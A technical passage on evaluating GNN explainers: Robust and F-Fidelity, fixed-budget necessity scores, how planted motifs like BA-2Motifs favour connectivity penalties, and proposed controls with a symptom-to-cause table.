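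This check treats the planted motif as the correct explanation, so it assumes that each network used the whole motif. It shows that robust scores correlate with plausibility on these benchmarks, but not that they would detect a network that relied on something else.

F-Fidelity combines the two remedies. It fine-tunes the network once on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β, and never removes more than that share during the test. With β = 0.1, a graph of 60 edges loses at most six, even if the explanation contains 30. The random removals don't depend on any explainer, so they can't reveal which parts an explainer selected, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to score both the penalised and the unpenalised masks. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the method on images, time series and text, so it still needs validation on graphs. The fine-tuned network is also a substitute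 for the original, so a user should at least check that the two make the same predictions on complete graphs.

Robust Fidelity is the better default for questions about one particular network, because it tests that network. If different masks score best on ordinary and robust fidelity, a likely reason is that the network was tested on graphs unlike those it was trained on.

### Scores that ignore irrelevant edges

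Even when a test avoids unfamiliar graphs, the evaluator must choose a faithfulness score. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, Azzolin and colleagues show that the usual scores all alter either the explanation or the rest of the graph and measure how much the network's output changes. The scores differ in which alterations they permit and how they measure the change. Azzolin and colleagues prove that changing the permitted alterations can shift a score across its entire range, depending on the network and the graph.

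In one experiment, GSAT scored 78 for sufficiency when the test could swap the rest of the graph for material from another graph, and 84 when it only deleted a fixed number of edges. LECI, another model that selects a subgraph, scored 81 and 82, so it scored higher than GSAT on the first test and lower on the second. These differences are about as large as the spread between training runs, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the proof.

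Their result on necessity matters more for a shared-node penalty. Fid+ and its robust version don't depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. In the earlier graph of a triangle with three leaf edges, the network's prediction depends only on the triangle. Removing either the triangle or every edge lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, and keeping either set preserves the prediction. The triangle and the whole graph therefore both have a Fid+ of 0.76 and a Fid− of 0, so these scores don't show when a strong penalty has expanded the explanation from one to the other. Robust Fid+ doesn't distinguish them either, because it deletes each triangle edge with the same probability in both cases.

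Their alternative deletes a fixed number b of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. With b = 1, if the explanation is the triangle, the deletion always breaks it, and the average fall is 0.76. If the explanation is the whole graph, the deletion breaks the triangle only half the time, and the average fall is 0.38. When Azzolin and colleagues expanded GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fid+ barely changed (18 to 21), but the fixed-budget score fell from 54 to 34.

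The budget b should be the same for every graph in a dataset, for example a share of the average graph size. Suppose instead that b is 10% of each graph's own edges, and that an explanation has two edges, only one of which matters. In a graph of 10 edges, the test deletes one of the explanation's two edges, and half the time this is the one that matters. In a graph of 20 edges, it deletes both, so the same explanation appears twice as necessary.

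Testing at a single budget can still miss redundant evidence. In the five-node graph with two marked nodes, the probability falls by 0.12 at b = 1 whether the explanation contains one path or both. At b = 2, it still falls by 0.12 for the explanation with one path, but by an average of 0.62 for the explanation with both. A score that counts only changes in the predicted class is zero for the single path at both budgets. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues prove more generally that such a score is above zero only if the explanation overlaps with every minimal set of edges that guarantees the prediction.

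A perfect faithfulness score isn't a sensible target. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for networks that give different graphs different representations, the only strictly faithful explanation of a whole-graph prediction is the whole graph. Plotting faithfulness against explanation size is more useful, because it shows what each additional edge contributes.

### Why planted motifs flatter the penalty

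Many papers avoid these difficulties by measuring how well an explainer recovers a planted motif. The common motifs are houses, rings and grids, which are all connected, so a penalty that favours connected masks already encodes part of the answer.

A small calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose an explainer gives each edge of a ring a score of 1 and every other edge a score of 0, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then 0.76. Averaging each edge's score with those of two edges that touch it, as a rough stand-in for the penalty, raises the AUC to 0.89, because all three edges inside the ring have the same true score and averaging only reduces the noise. If the evidence were single edges far apart, averaging would mix each one with two irrelevant neighbours, and the AUC against edges elsewhere in the graph would fall to 0.66.

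This gain is legitimate only if the network used the whole ring, as the earlier example of a house with an unused roof edge showed.

BA-2Motifs, a benchmark in which a network has to tell houses from rings, illustrates this problem. Amara and colleagues note that its five-node house contains the five-node ring. The two shapes differ by one edge, so a network could recognise the house by that edge alone, yet the annotation marks all six of the house's edges. If the network did use only that edge, a penalty that added the other five to the explanation would improve the AUC but make the explanation less faithful. Amara and colleagues built their own benchmark from houses and grids because neither shape contains the other.

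### Controls for shape

Two proposed controls would separate evidence about the network from the effect of the shape that the penalty favours. The studies above have not tested either control.

One test uses a network that has to rely on evidence in two separate places. Each graph can have two different motifs attached to distant parts of it, and is labelled positive only if both are present. The dataset should contain equal numbers of graphs with both motifs, only the first, only the second and neither. Decoy shapes should equalise the numbers of nodes and edges, or the network could count those instead. A network that detects only one of the motifs can't exceed 75% accuracy on these graphs, so accuracy near 100% is good evidence that it uses both. The correct mask for a positive graph then has two pieces.

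The explainer should find both motifs at λ = 0. As λ grows, the tester records how often the mask loses one motif and how often it fills in the path between them. For two rings joined by a path of five edges, the correct mask has four disagreeing pairs, two at each end of the path. If the size weight is 0.05, the squared penalty is unweighted and both rings stay in the mask, the best mask includes one path edge at each end once λ exceeds 0.05 and the whole path once λ exceeds 0.075.

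The existing benchmark BA-MultiShapes comes close to this control. It labels a graph positive if exactly two of three shapes are present, so the label also depends on the third shape being absent, which an edge mask cannot show. Di Mauro and colleagues' Synth-Dist is a useful counterpart. Each of its graphs contains two houses, and the label depends on whether they are close together, so the path between them matters. A good explainer should mark the path in Synth-Dist but not in the proposed control. If a penalised explainer marks it in both, the path comes from the penalty.

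The other control is a set of random masks that are as smooth as the penalised one. Each starts as k random edges, where k is the number of edges in the penalised mask. The procedure repeatedly swaps a marked edge for an unmarked one, keeping the swaps that bring the mask's penalty closer to that of the penalised mask, and never runs the network. A hundred such masks are then scored in the same way as the penalised mask. If the penalised mask's fidelity lies within their usual range, its shape alone could account for its score. Ordinary random masks can't test this because they are scattered, which may be enough to make them score worse when edges are deleted.

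Earlier studies have compared explanations with random ones. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) examined several self-explainable models and, according to Azzolin and colleagues, found classifiers that seem more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations. In GInX-Eval, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the annotated edges on every annotated dataset except a dataset of benzene rings.

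Another useful test is to smooth the λ = 0 mask after fitting, by averaging the values of edges that share a node until its penalty matches that of the mask fitted with the penalty. If the smoothed mask scores as well, including the penalty in the loss had no benefit.

### From symptom to likely cause

The same symptom can be harmless, for example when the network really uses every edge at a hub, so each cause below comes with a check.

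| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The mask marks all edges of a hub | An unweighted penalty charges heavily for splitting the hub's many pairs | Refit with the weight 1/(d − 1), then suppress the hub's edges singly and in groups |
| The mask fills in the path between two separate parts | λ is so high that marking the path costs less than the disagreements at its ends | Suppress only the path; if the output barely changes, the penalty probably added it |
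| The fit to the prediction worsens while overlap with the annotated motif rises | The penalty favours the motif's shape, but the network uses only part of it or something else | Score the annotated motif itself, and lower λ |
| One of two separate parts disappears as λ rises | Dropping the part saves more in penalty and size than it costs in fit | Suppress each part alone, then both together |
| Fid− stays good while fixed-budget necessity falls | The mask has taken in irrelevant edges | Compare the masks again at equal numbers of edges |
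| The penalised mask wins under deletion but loses under suppression | Deletion changed the weights on the surviving edges | Repeat the comparison on a GIN, where the two must agree |
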